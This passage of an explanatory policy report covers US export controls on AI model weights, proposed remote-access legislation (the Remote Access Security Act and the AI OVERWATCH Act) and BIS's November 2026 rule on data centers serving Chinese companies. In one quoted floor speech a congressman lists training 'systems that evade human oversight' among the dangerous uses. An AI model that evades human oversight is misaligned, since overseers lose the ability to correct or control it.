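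An exporter could apply this test itself once BIS had published guidance, or the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published technical opinions, for it to use. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification. To give exporters some certainty, the rule provided that the number of operations in the test should not fall as training methods improved.

### Who could receive controlled weights

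The license requirement applied to every destination, with a broad exception for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these places could receive controlled weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. Any parent company also had to be headquartered in one of these places.

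BIS would review applications for all other recipients under a presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to recipients in China and in countries such as India, Switzerland and Poland, although the chip controls treated those countries differently from China.

The bank could still use the model. Under the exception for US companies, an American developer could keep the weights in a secure data center in Zurich and sell the bank access to the model's answers. BIS stated that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, which was consistent with its 2014 opinion on software that stays on the provider's server. BIS wanted people around the world to be able to use American models, so it tried to control only where the weights were.

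Letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco inspect controlled weights would ordinarily be a deemed export to India. The rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, so American laboratories did not need a license for each foreign researcher they employed. The EAR's definition of such employees includes long-term contract workers who work full time under the company's direction.

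### Models trained abroad and the duties of cloud companies

BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule so that developers could not avoid the control by training models abroad. Earlier rules of this kind covered goods made in foreign factories that depended on US technology. The new rule treated a data center as the factory, its AI chips as "major components" of the plant, and the model's weights as the product. Weights that met the definition in 4E091 were subject to the EAR if the model was trained on chips that were themselves subject to the EAR and on the control list.

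Suppose a French company used Nvidia chips in Marseille to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have needed a license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, which BIS would probably have refused. The exception would have allowed it to send them to a Canadian customer with a secure facility. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have exempted it from the rule. The rule did not apply to models trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, but BIS believed that training a model of this size required advanced chips, many of which were under US jurisdiction.

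BIS added a "red flag" for cloud companies to its guidance on knowing one's customers. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter must look into before going ahead. This one applied when a provider helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 allies. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

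Under BIS's 2009 opinion, a provider with a data center in Virginia did not export a model when its customer in Shenzhen transferred the finished weights to China. The new guidance left that view in place but warned that the provider might have aided and abetted a violation if the customer exported the weights without a license. Unlike the opinion, this warning gave providers a reason to ask about their customers' nationality and plans. It depended on the 10^26 threshold, however, so a provider could ignore it when renting chips for smaller training runs.

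BIS put a stricter condition on chips sold to companies in allied countries under the rule's license exception. The buyer had to promise not to let any company based outside the United States and the 18 allies rent the chips to train a 4E091 model, unless BIS approved.

### The threshold against later evidence

Less than two years later, the threshold looked much too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and noted that the figures include training after the initial stage.

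If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic could probably have sent the weights of several of its best models to a company in China without a license under that entry. The main uncertainty is how BIS would have counted training operations. If Anthropic trained some of these models largely on unpublished text from a bigger one, the rule would have added the bigger model's operations to their totals. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold. So the control might have covered the largest models while missing others good enough to compete with them.

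BIS was right that a model trained with more computing power tends to be better, as long as the method stays the same. But methods improve, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. Training a model as good as one that was at the threshold in January 2025 would then take only 5 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.5 × 10^25 the year after.

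The rule had no automatic way to correct for this. The exclusion for closed models could widen as open models improved, but better training methods could not narrow it. Unless BIS amended the rule, the control could only weaken relative to what models could do. BIS could have lowered the threshold to, say, 10^25, but that would have covered older, weaker models trained less efficiently. It would also have had to keep lowering the threshold with little reliable information. Kaplan, for example, wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

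Efficient training also makes it harder for chip controls to support weight controls. BIS argued that a country without the weights of an advanced model could not train its own unless it had thousands of advanced chips. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second in training, about 32,000 of them can complete 10^26 operations in three months. A model that needs a third as many operations takes fewer than 11,000 chips in the same time. backslashN worried that this would weaken proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous models might soon be trained on clusters too small to monitor. A rule like 4E091 has the same problem, although thousands of advanced chips are still hard to buy in secret.

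#### Defining models by what they can do

The ENFORCE Act's interim definition was based on dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons or break into computers, so it would have covered a model with those abilities however efficiently its developer had trained it. It would also have suited small, specialized models better than 4E091's threshold of 10^26 training operations. One of BIS's examples of a dangerous system was a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts make weapons, and training such a model could easily take far fewer operations than that. The 2023 executive order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but BIS did not include one in 4E091.

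A developer can count operations from its own records and can usually predict the total before training starts. A model's abilities are harder to establish, because the developer has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and how hard to try to bring them out, and another team may later draw stronger abilities from the same model. An exporter facing criminal penalties needs to know whether its file is controlled before sending it, and BIS would need to be able to prove in court that it was.

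AI companies are looking for other measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect gains in pretraining efficiency. But Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

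A better rule might use the number of training operations to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide which models need a license. The operations threshold could then be low, because crossing it would only require the developer to run tests. The government would still have to choose the tests and keep them up to date, which 4E091 mostly avoided.

### How the control ended

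The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Kharon, a research company, reported that week that Commerce also objected to the burden of the rule's requirements. Companies and allied governments had protested as well. These complaints were about the rule as a whole, and Commerce gave no separate reason for dropping the weights control. At the same time, BIS issued three guidance documents that focused more narrowly on China and included its warning about training AI models for military-intelligence or weapons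 work.

4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Commerce promised a formal rescission and a replacement. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). According to BIS's published regulatory plans, the rule was to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, with a "more streamlined framework" to follow. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13 (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, from the same blog), without a public explanation.

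Exporters still faced a license requirement that was legally in effect but that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk for themselves. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress, which can vote to overturn new rules. GAO concluded on May 12, 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it. It did not reach the same conclusion about the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet carried it out.

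BIS removed 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule in its November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for the chips themselves. The separate foreign direct product rule for weights and the red flag for cloud companies applied only to items in 4E091, so without that entry they cover nothing.

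### What control of weights remains

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no general entry for AI model weights. BIS may still treat an unpublished weights file from the United States as technology subject to the EAR, in which case the general restrictions apply. The developer would then need a license to send the file to an organization on the Entity List, to most customers in heavily embargoed countries such as Iran, or to anyone the developer knows will use the model for a forbidden purpose. Existing controls on US persons remain in force.

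None of this would normally stop an American developer from selling the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary commercial company in Shenzhen. The developer has a strong business reason not to sell them, because the buyer could run the model without paying for each use and might resell it. BIS could restore the control without waiting for Congress by adding a new entry to the list, as it did in January 2025.

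## The Remote Access Security Act and the 2027 defense bill

BIS could put model weights on its control list without new legislation, because sending a weights file abroad is an export. ECRA gives BIS no general power over renting out chips, which is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would give BIS that power. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not done so by early December, when congressional leaders were preparing to add remote access language to the annual defense bill.

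### A fourth activity beside export, reexport and transfer

The text that the House passed, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would make remote access an activity that ECRA regulates, alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. It opens with a definition, and most of the rest consists of small insertions that put the new term beside the old ones throughout the statute. These insertions are dull to read, but they would extend most of BIS's main powers to remote access:

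- BIS could require a license for remote access, attach conditions to the license, and restrict access by foreign organizations that it has listed as threats.
- It could notify an individual company that it needs a license. BIS did this to Nvidia in August 2022, before it had a general rule on AI chips.
- It could investigate and penalize unlicensed access, and ban violators from using or providing remote access in the future.
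- It would have to keep license applications confidential, so the public would not usually learn which customers had asked for access.

Suppose again that a company in Shenzhen wants to rent a thousand AI chips in Virginia. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, the cloud provider is not an exporter. Several of the bill's insertions cover remote access "including the provision thereof", so BIS could require the provider to apply for a license before opening the account. A provider that opened the account without a license could face a fine even though nothing had left Virginia.

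Under the bill, the weights of the finished model would still be a separate item, so the Shenzhen company could transfer them to China when the rental ended unless BIS had also restored a control on weights.

### What the definition covers

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The access must be "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

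#### Who is using what, and from where

Under ECRA, foreign persons include companies not organized in the United States and most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. They do not have to be abroad. An Indian researcher on a student visa in Boston is a foreign person, so the researcher's login to a cluster in Virginia could count as remote access.

The definition could also miss some of the users who most worry the sponsors. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person. Employees in Shenzhen who log in through the subsidiary's account are foreign persons, so their access would count. But if the subsidiary's American employees trained a model on rented chips and emailed it to Shenzhen, their use of the chips would probably fall outside the definition.

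Access also counts as remote only if the user is somewhere other than where the chips are. A Chinese team could fly to Malaysia with its training data on hard drives, train a model at a terminal inside the data center, and fly home with it. This would not be remote access, although the team would end up with the same model as if it had used the chips from China.

The definition is broad mainly because it uses the word "item," and US jurisdiction over items extends far beyond the country's borders. BIS could therefore regulate a Malaysian company that rents out its own Nvidia chips, which the ENFORCE Act's controls on US persons would not have allowed.

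Software is also an item, so the bill might cover access to closed-weight models. A customer in Beijing who sends a question to a model in Virginia arguably gains remote access to both the model and the chip it runs on. BIS's 2014 opinion would not rule out this reading, because the new power would not depend on an export. The counterargument is that the customer receives only an answer and never controls the program or the chip. The bill does not specify how much control over an item counts as "access" to it. BIS would have to decide, because otherwise a rule intended for companies that rent clusters to train models could cover everyone who uses a chatbot.

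#### Negligence and criminal intent

The four mental states in the definition come from criminal law and range from acting purposefully to carelessly failing to notice a risk. Their use here is odd because they describe the foreign user's access, not the provider's conduct. A Chinese company that rents chips under a false name gains access purposefully, even if the provider checked carefully. If a cloud company's software sends a customer's job to a controlled chip without the customer's knowledge, the customer may not have gained "remote access."

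This leaves it unclear whether a deceived provider would be liable. BIS can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew about them. Cloud companies would therefore want any BIS rule to require knowledge, or at least to protect providers that made reasonable checks.

The definition ends with a saving clause that keeps it from lowering the mental state prosecutors must prove for criminal liability. ECRA's criminal penalties apply to willful violations, so a company could be fined for carelessness alone, but its managers could not go to prison for it.

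#### The Secretary's finding

The finding of serious risk is the only part of the definition that limits which technologies and countries BIS could choose, and it does not limit them much. The Secretary has to find only that use of the item "could" pose a serious risk, and the bill sets no criteria for that finding. It is also unclear whether the Secretary would make one finding for a whole class, such as all advanced AI chips, or would have to consider particular users and uses.

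A company that thought the finding was baseless would struggle to challenge it, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to sue federal agencies.

### A power that BIS would still have to use

The Shenzhen company could still rent its chips immediately after the bill became law. Latham & Watkins explains that before any restrictions took effect, BIS would have to issue regulations specifying which items were restricted, who needed a license, and how it would judge applications. BIS could limit the restrictions to certain items, users or uses, or write no rule at all.

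ECRA provides that the President "shall control" exports, and the bill would add remote access to the same provision. The President would therefore have a duty to control remote access, but only where the Secretary has found a serious risk, because other access does not meet the definition. The bill does not require the Secretary to look for such risks.

The House bill would give BIS the authority to control remote access but leave it to BIS to impose the controls, though supporters have sometimes described the bill as if it were the control itself. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who led his party's side of the House debate, said that it "demands that the administration act", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, a foreign policy advocacy group, wrote in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), that as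 a result of the bill, adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled American technology. The endorsement also lists three steps needed to close the gap, of which the House bill would provide only the last: prohibiting the access, making cloud providers check who their customers are, and establishing clear authority to enforce the rules.

The bill requires the Secretary to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed of planned rules on remote access. The Secretary would have to explain the security risk, how the rule would address it, and how the rule might affect the US economy. The committees could receive this information in a classified setting, and BIS would not need their approval.

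### Three versions of the bill

The House passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate and expired with that Congress. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the measure as H.R. 2683 in April 2025. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Senate companion, S. 3519, in December 2025, joined by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. The law firm Latham & Watkins compared the three bills.

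| Version | Progress | Technologies or uses it names |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8152 | Passed the House in September 2024; expired in January 2025 | Included remote access to quantum computers |
| H.R. 2683, as passed by the House | Passed on January 12, 2026; went to the Senate Banking Committee | None |
| S. 3519 | Introduced in December 2025; went to the Senate Banking Committee | Training AI models that could help people design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could conduct offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights |

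The weapons and cyber uses in S. 3519 resemble the dangers in the ENFORCE Act's interim definition of a covered AI system. But S. 3519 uses them to describe models a customer might train on rented chips, so BIS could act before the model existed.

Latham & Watkins describes the Senate text as saying that remote access "includes" these uses, which suggests that they are examples and BIS could restrict others. The examples would still give BIS some idea of what Congress wanted, and a company could cite them if BIS restricted something quite unrelated. The House text contains no such guidance.

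One of the bill's own cosponsors described a much narrower measure to the House. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern", specifically those from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He gave three examples of dangerous activities:

- surveillance that undermines human rights, through spyware, location tracking or biometric identification;
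- training AI models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or systems that evade human oversight;
- using tools designed for offensive cyber operations.

None of this is in the text the House passed, which covers "a foreign person" from any country and lists no uses. FDD Action's June 2026 endorsement also refers to "foreign persons of concern" from the same four countries. Baumgartner and FDD Action were probably both describing an earlier draft or the Senate's version. A court would start from the words of the statute, so a German company could not rely on Baumgartner's speech to show that the law did not apply to it.

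### How far the power could reach beyond AI

An engineer in Bangalore might work for an Indian company that designs mobile phone chips with subscription software running on an American supplier's servers in Oregon. BIS controls exports of some chip design software because companies use it to design the most advanced chips.

The supplier is not exporting the software under the 2014 opinion, but under the House bill the engineer is a foreign person using a US item over a network. BIS could require a license if the Secretary found that such use could pose a serious risk. The bill's definition would cover the engineer even though India is a friendly country and the engineer is not training an AI model. It would also cover an engineer in Munich who works for a US company and uses software on that company's servers in Ohio.

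Latham & Watkins advises companies across the cloud industry to prepare for the bill, even if they have nothing to do with AI. It suggests they screen customers and suppliers, revise their contracts, and plan for losing access to a service while a license application is pending. For an engineering team that works in the cloud all day, losing access for a few weeks could cost more than the subscription.

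The sponsors say BIS should have the same authority over use as over sale. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that if "you can't buy it", "you shouldn't be able to rent it either." He also wanted every administration to have the flexibility to restrict China's access to advanced AI through the cloud. Baumgartner argued that the government should be able to control remote access to any critical technology whose export it can prohibit.

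This answer is reasonable up to a point. ECRA already gives BIS jurisdiction over almost every American product, and BIS does not restrict most trade in them. Broad power over remote access would not mean that BIS intended to require a license for every foreign user of an accounting program. A fixed list of dangerous uses might also become outdated, because AI is changing quickly.

But the bill goes further than Huizenga's principle, because it covers items that a foreign customer is free to buy. Congress could have limited the new power to items that already need a license for export to the user's country, plus any specified military or weapons uses. That would have covered the Chinese tenant of an AI cluster and excluded most ordinary cloud software. Comparing a rental to a shipment also understates the work of checking customers. An exporter can check a shipment once, whereas a cloud company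 might have thousands of customers whose employees log in every day from different places.

### The votes in the House

Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 on April 7, 2025, with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat. The original cosponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had also sponsored the ENFORCE Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0 later that month.

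In January 2026 the House considered the Remote Access Security Act under "suspension of the rules", a procedure for bills with broad support. Each side gets 20 minutes to debate, members cannot propose amendments from the floor, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority. The House passed the act by 369 to 22, with about 94 percent of those voting in favor.

No member spoke against the bill, so it is unclear from the debate whether the 22 who voted no shared the lawyers' worries about its breadth. The only disagreement was over the Trump administration. Amo said that President Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, which left no clear or consistent safeguards against adversaries using American chips remotely. (At that point BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not rescinded it.) He also criticized the administration for loosening controls on chips for data centers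 in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Republican speakers did not respond to either criticism.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, which handles export controls and already had S. 3519. In March 2026, Latham & Watkins thought the measure had a fair chance of eventually becoming law. In June, with no Senate vote expected soon, Lawler proposed adding it to the House's defense bill.

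### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The remote access language in the final defense negotiations is part of a different bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate on April 30, 2026 with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators. A House version, H.R. 6875, went through the Foreign Affairs Committee.

The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), is mainly about selling chips. Its license requirement would apply to companies located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country in Country Group D:5 that the Secretary of State adds. The bill would treat two groups of chips differently:

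- "Covered" chips include those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with very fast memory. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, is one. BIS could eventually license these chips for sale to China.
- "Restricted" chips have a TPP of 21,000 or more, or meet lower thresholds and first went on sale after January 1, 2026. Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS would have to refuse every license for these.

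The bill as introduced would have cancelled existing licenses for covered chips. BIS would then have had to reject new applications within one business day until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the ban could have lasted as long as Commerce took to write it. Once the ban ended, Commerce would have had to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, with a certification that the buyer would not help the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber work of a country of concern.

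#### Remote access in the April and July versions

The April text did not require a license for remote access. It used the term only in an exemption for "trusted" US companies, which could send covered chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have needed security standards, including for remote access, to prevent illicit use of its chips. It would also have had to check its customers and keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States. A company outside this program could have rented chips to a Chinese customer as before.

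Senator Jim Banks's office described a revised version in July. Commerce would have to certify to Congress that an export would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties" before it licensed less advanced AI chips, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months.

This measure is much narrower than S. 3519. If Alibaba applied to import H200s, for example, Commerce would have to consider whether an unauthorized organization might use them over a network. The certification would be a condition for approving an export license, so it would not give BIS power over a Malaysian company that already owned its chips and rented them to Alibaba.

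#### The language in the December negotiations

The clause under negotiation in December seems to go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws partly on Bloomberg, describes language aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. McCormick, the lead sponsor of S. 3519, backed the clause. Congressional leaders had not released the text as of December 4, so it was unknown how closely the clause follows S. 3519.

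If negotiators copied S. 3519, the clause would give BIS a general power over remote access, with the Senate's AI uses as examples, and BIS could decide whether to use it. If they followed the rest of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the clause would probably cover only advanced AI chips but might make a license compulsory. That approach would not affect the engineer in Bangalore. It could also cover the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company, because coverage under the Act depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, whereas the House bill applies only if the user is a foreign person.

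### The defense bill as of early December 2026

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century. A president who opposes a measure added to it must either accept the measure or veto the whole bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill to the full Senate on June 15, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House passed its own version by 216 to 214 in July, according to a press release from Congresswoman Kat Cammack (2026), a Florida Republican.

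Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured" the AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the Senate bill. This was premature because the Act was going into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's managers agree on and the Senate then has to adopt. Senate Democrats voted that afternoon against beginning debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to a news report that Banks's office republished as *Tech* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, an October description of the bills by Cooper and Burke (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, still relied on the Senate committee's version.

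House and Senate leaders later agreed to include three chip bills in a combined text, according to Faisal. The bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act; the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported AI chips. They still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and he gave it on December 3. He had not publicly signaled support before then, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

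#### Industry and White House positions

Technology companies had lobbied against all three bills. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress in November to pass the defense bill without them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he presented this as a way to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

Similar opposition succeeded in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove another of Banks's measures, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. At a Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. He also acknowledged that people were smuggling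 computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The White House had not publicly endorsed the three bills as of December 3. Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as writing President Trump's chip policy into law, which may make it easier for the administration to accept. But the Act would also limit how the administration could change that policy, and the remote access clause could add a subject that the January rule on H200 sales only partly covered.

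Both chambers still have to pass the combined text, and the President has to sign it. If leaders drop the remote access language, supporters will have little time to pass it separately, because H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

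## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

BIS used its existing powers to restrict some remote access without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

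The license covers exporting the chips, not renting them out. BIS has long imposed end-use controls on exports for missile and chemical weapons work, and section 744.24 adds large-scale renting to Chinese companies to the controlled end uses.

BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", because of a recent executive order, but it covers the same AI chips as before.

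BIS relied on ECRA to put the rule into force without first asking for public comments, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The agency is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could revise the rule afterward.

### The May 2025 guidance

BIS had taken a smaller step on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models for companies from China and other D:5 countries. The statement warned that existing end-use controls might require a license if someone knew that a model was meant for a weapons of mass destruction program or a military-intelligence user. It described three ways this could happen:

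- A supplier sends chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train the model.
- A cloud provider changes the end use or end user of chips it already has.
- An American supports the training, for example under a service contract.

In the second case, BIS suggested that a data center could make an in-country transfer by taking on a new customer, even if the chips did not move or change owners.

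The guidance created no new license requirement, and whether it applied depended on the model's purpose. A data center would not normally have needed a license under the guidance to rent chips to a Chinese company building a commercial chatbot, even if the Chinese military might later find the chatbot useful.

### When section 744.24 requires a license

BIS no longer has to show a military purpose. The new license requirement applies when a person exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them, knowing they will go into a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (a component of AI chips) sold separately.

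The section applies, mostly regardless of the data center's location, if the data center will provide computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. It therefore applies to a data center in Norway that serves a company from Shenzhen, although Johnson described the rule as restricting data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. It also covers indirect access, so the Norwegian data center's operator could not avoid it by renting to a middleman that the operator knows will pass the computing power on to that company.

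With one exception, the license requirement does not depend on what the customer does with the chips. A supplier would need a license even if a Chinese company rented them to forecast the weather. BIS justified this breadth by citing the danger that companies could use this much computing power to train or run AI models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation.

The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. This is a large change from BIS's 2009 opinion, under which cloud providers had no reason to ask where a customer came from. The opinion still matters for smaller rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule "materially narrows"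 BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed it by saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His statement goes further than the rule, because BIS could approve a lease to a Chinese company if it judged the risk acceptable. If the rule had set a presumption of denial, applicants could have expected a refusal.

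#### How many chips are "significant"

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. Converting this into a number of chips requires each chip's speed without "sparsity" (a shortcut that skips some calculations), because the EAR's measure excludes it.

Nvidia lists the main version of its H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold.

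The GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, performs 360,000 trillion such operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 2,880,000. Four racks have a combined TPP of 11,520,000, about 4 percent below the threshold, and a fifth would put the total well above it.

If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second, a company could train a model with roughly 2.4 × 10^24 operations on 757 H100s in three months. That is about one-fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The company could do more by training for longer, because TPP measures how fast chips work, not how long someone uses them. A customer with 750 H100s for a year gets 39 times as much computing as one with 1,000 for a week, but only the second customer's cluster is above 12,000,000 TPP.

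It is also unclear whether a data center has to add together the computing power it rents to different Chinese companies. BIS refers to "companies" in the rule's summary but to "an entity" in its explanation of the license requirement. If a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither rental reaches the threshold alone, but together they do, at about 12.7 million TPP, so a cautious provider would add them up.

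#### Linked data centers and foreign-made computers

Spreading chips over several buildings may not keep a company below the threshold, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a provider rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 near Kuala Lumpur. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. If the provider runs the two sites as one system, the total is 15.8 million and the rule applies, but if it runs them separately, neither reaches the threshold. The definition is particularly important to the many cloud companies that connect their data centers so that jobs can move between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing power that serves D:5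 and Macau customers from the rest, and comment on how BIS adds up the total.

Under section 744.24, the rule also removes the usual "de minimis" exemption for foreign-made goods with little US content if the reexporter knows about the forbidden end use. The requirement applies to covered US-origin chips even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign-made computer.

#### The exception for recommender systems

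The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products on shopping sites or choose posts on social media. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend shoes to its customers, and the data center would not need a license under section 744.24.

A chip used to recommend products during the day can be used to train a language model at night, so the provider would need some assurance about what its customer was running, perhaps through a contract or by monitoring the jobs. Monitoring is awkward for cloud companies, whose customers often want to keep their data and programs private. The two uses may also overlap, since a retailer might use a large language model to recommend products.

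### License requirements for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

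The rule exempts chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, but the sender must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data center in Singapore without this license. It would still need a license under section 744.24 if it planned to rent enough of them to a Chinese company.

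This part of the rule helps BIS with a weakness in section 744.24, which depends on what the supplier knows. A supplier that doesn't know who will rent the chips may not need a license under that section. But if the chips are going to a Malaysian company, the supplier now has to apply for a license anyway, and BIS can ask about the data center's customers and put conditions on the license. The supplier of a data center in Norway does not face the same automatic check.

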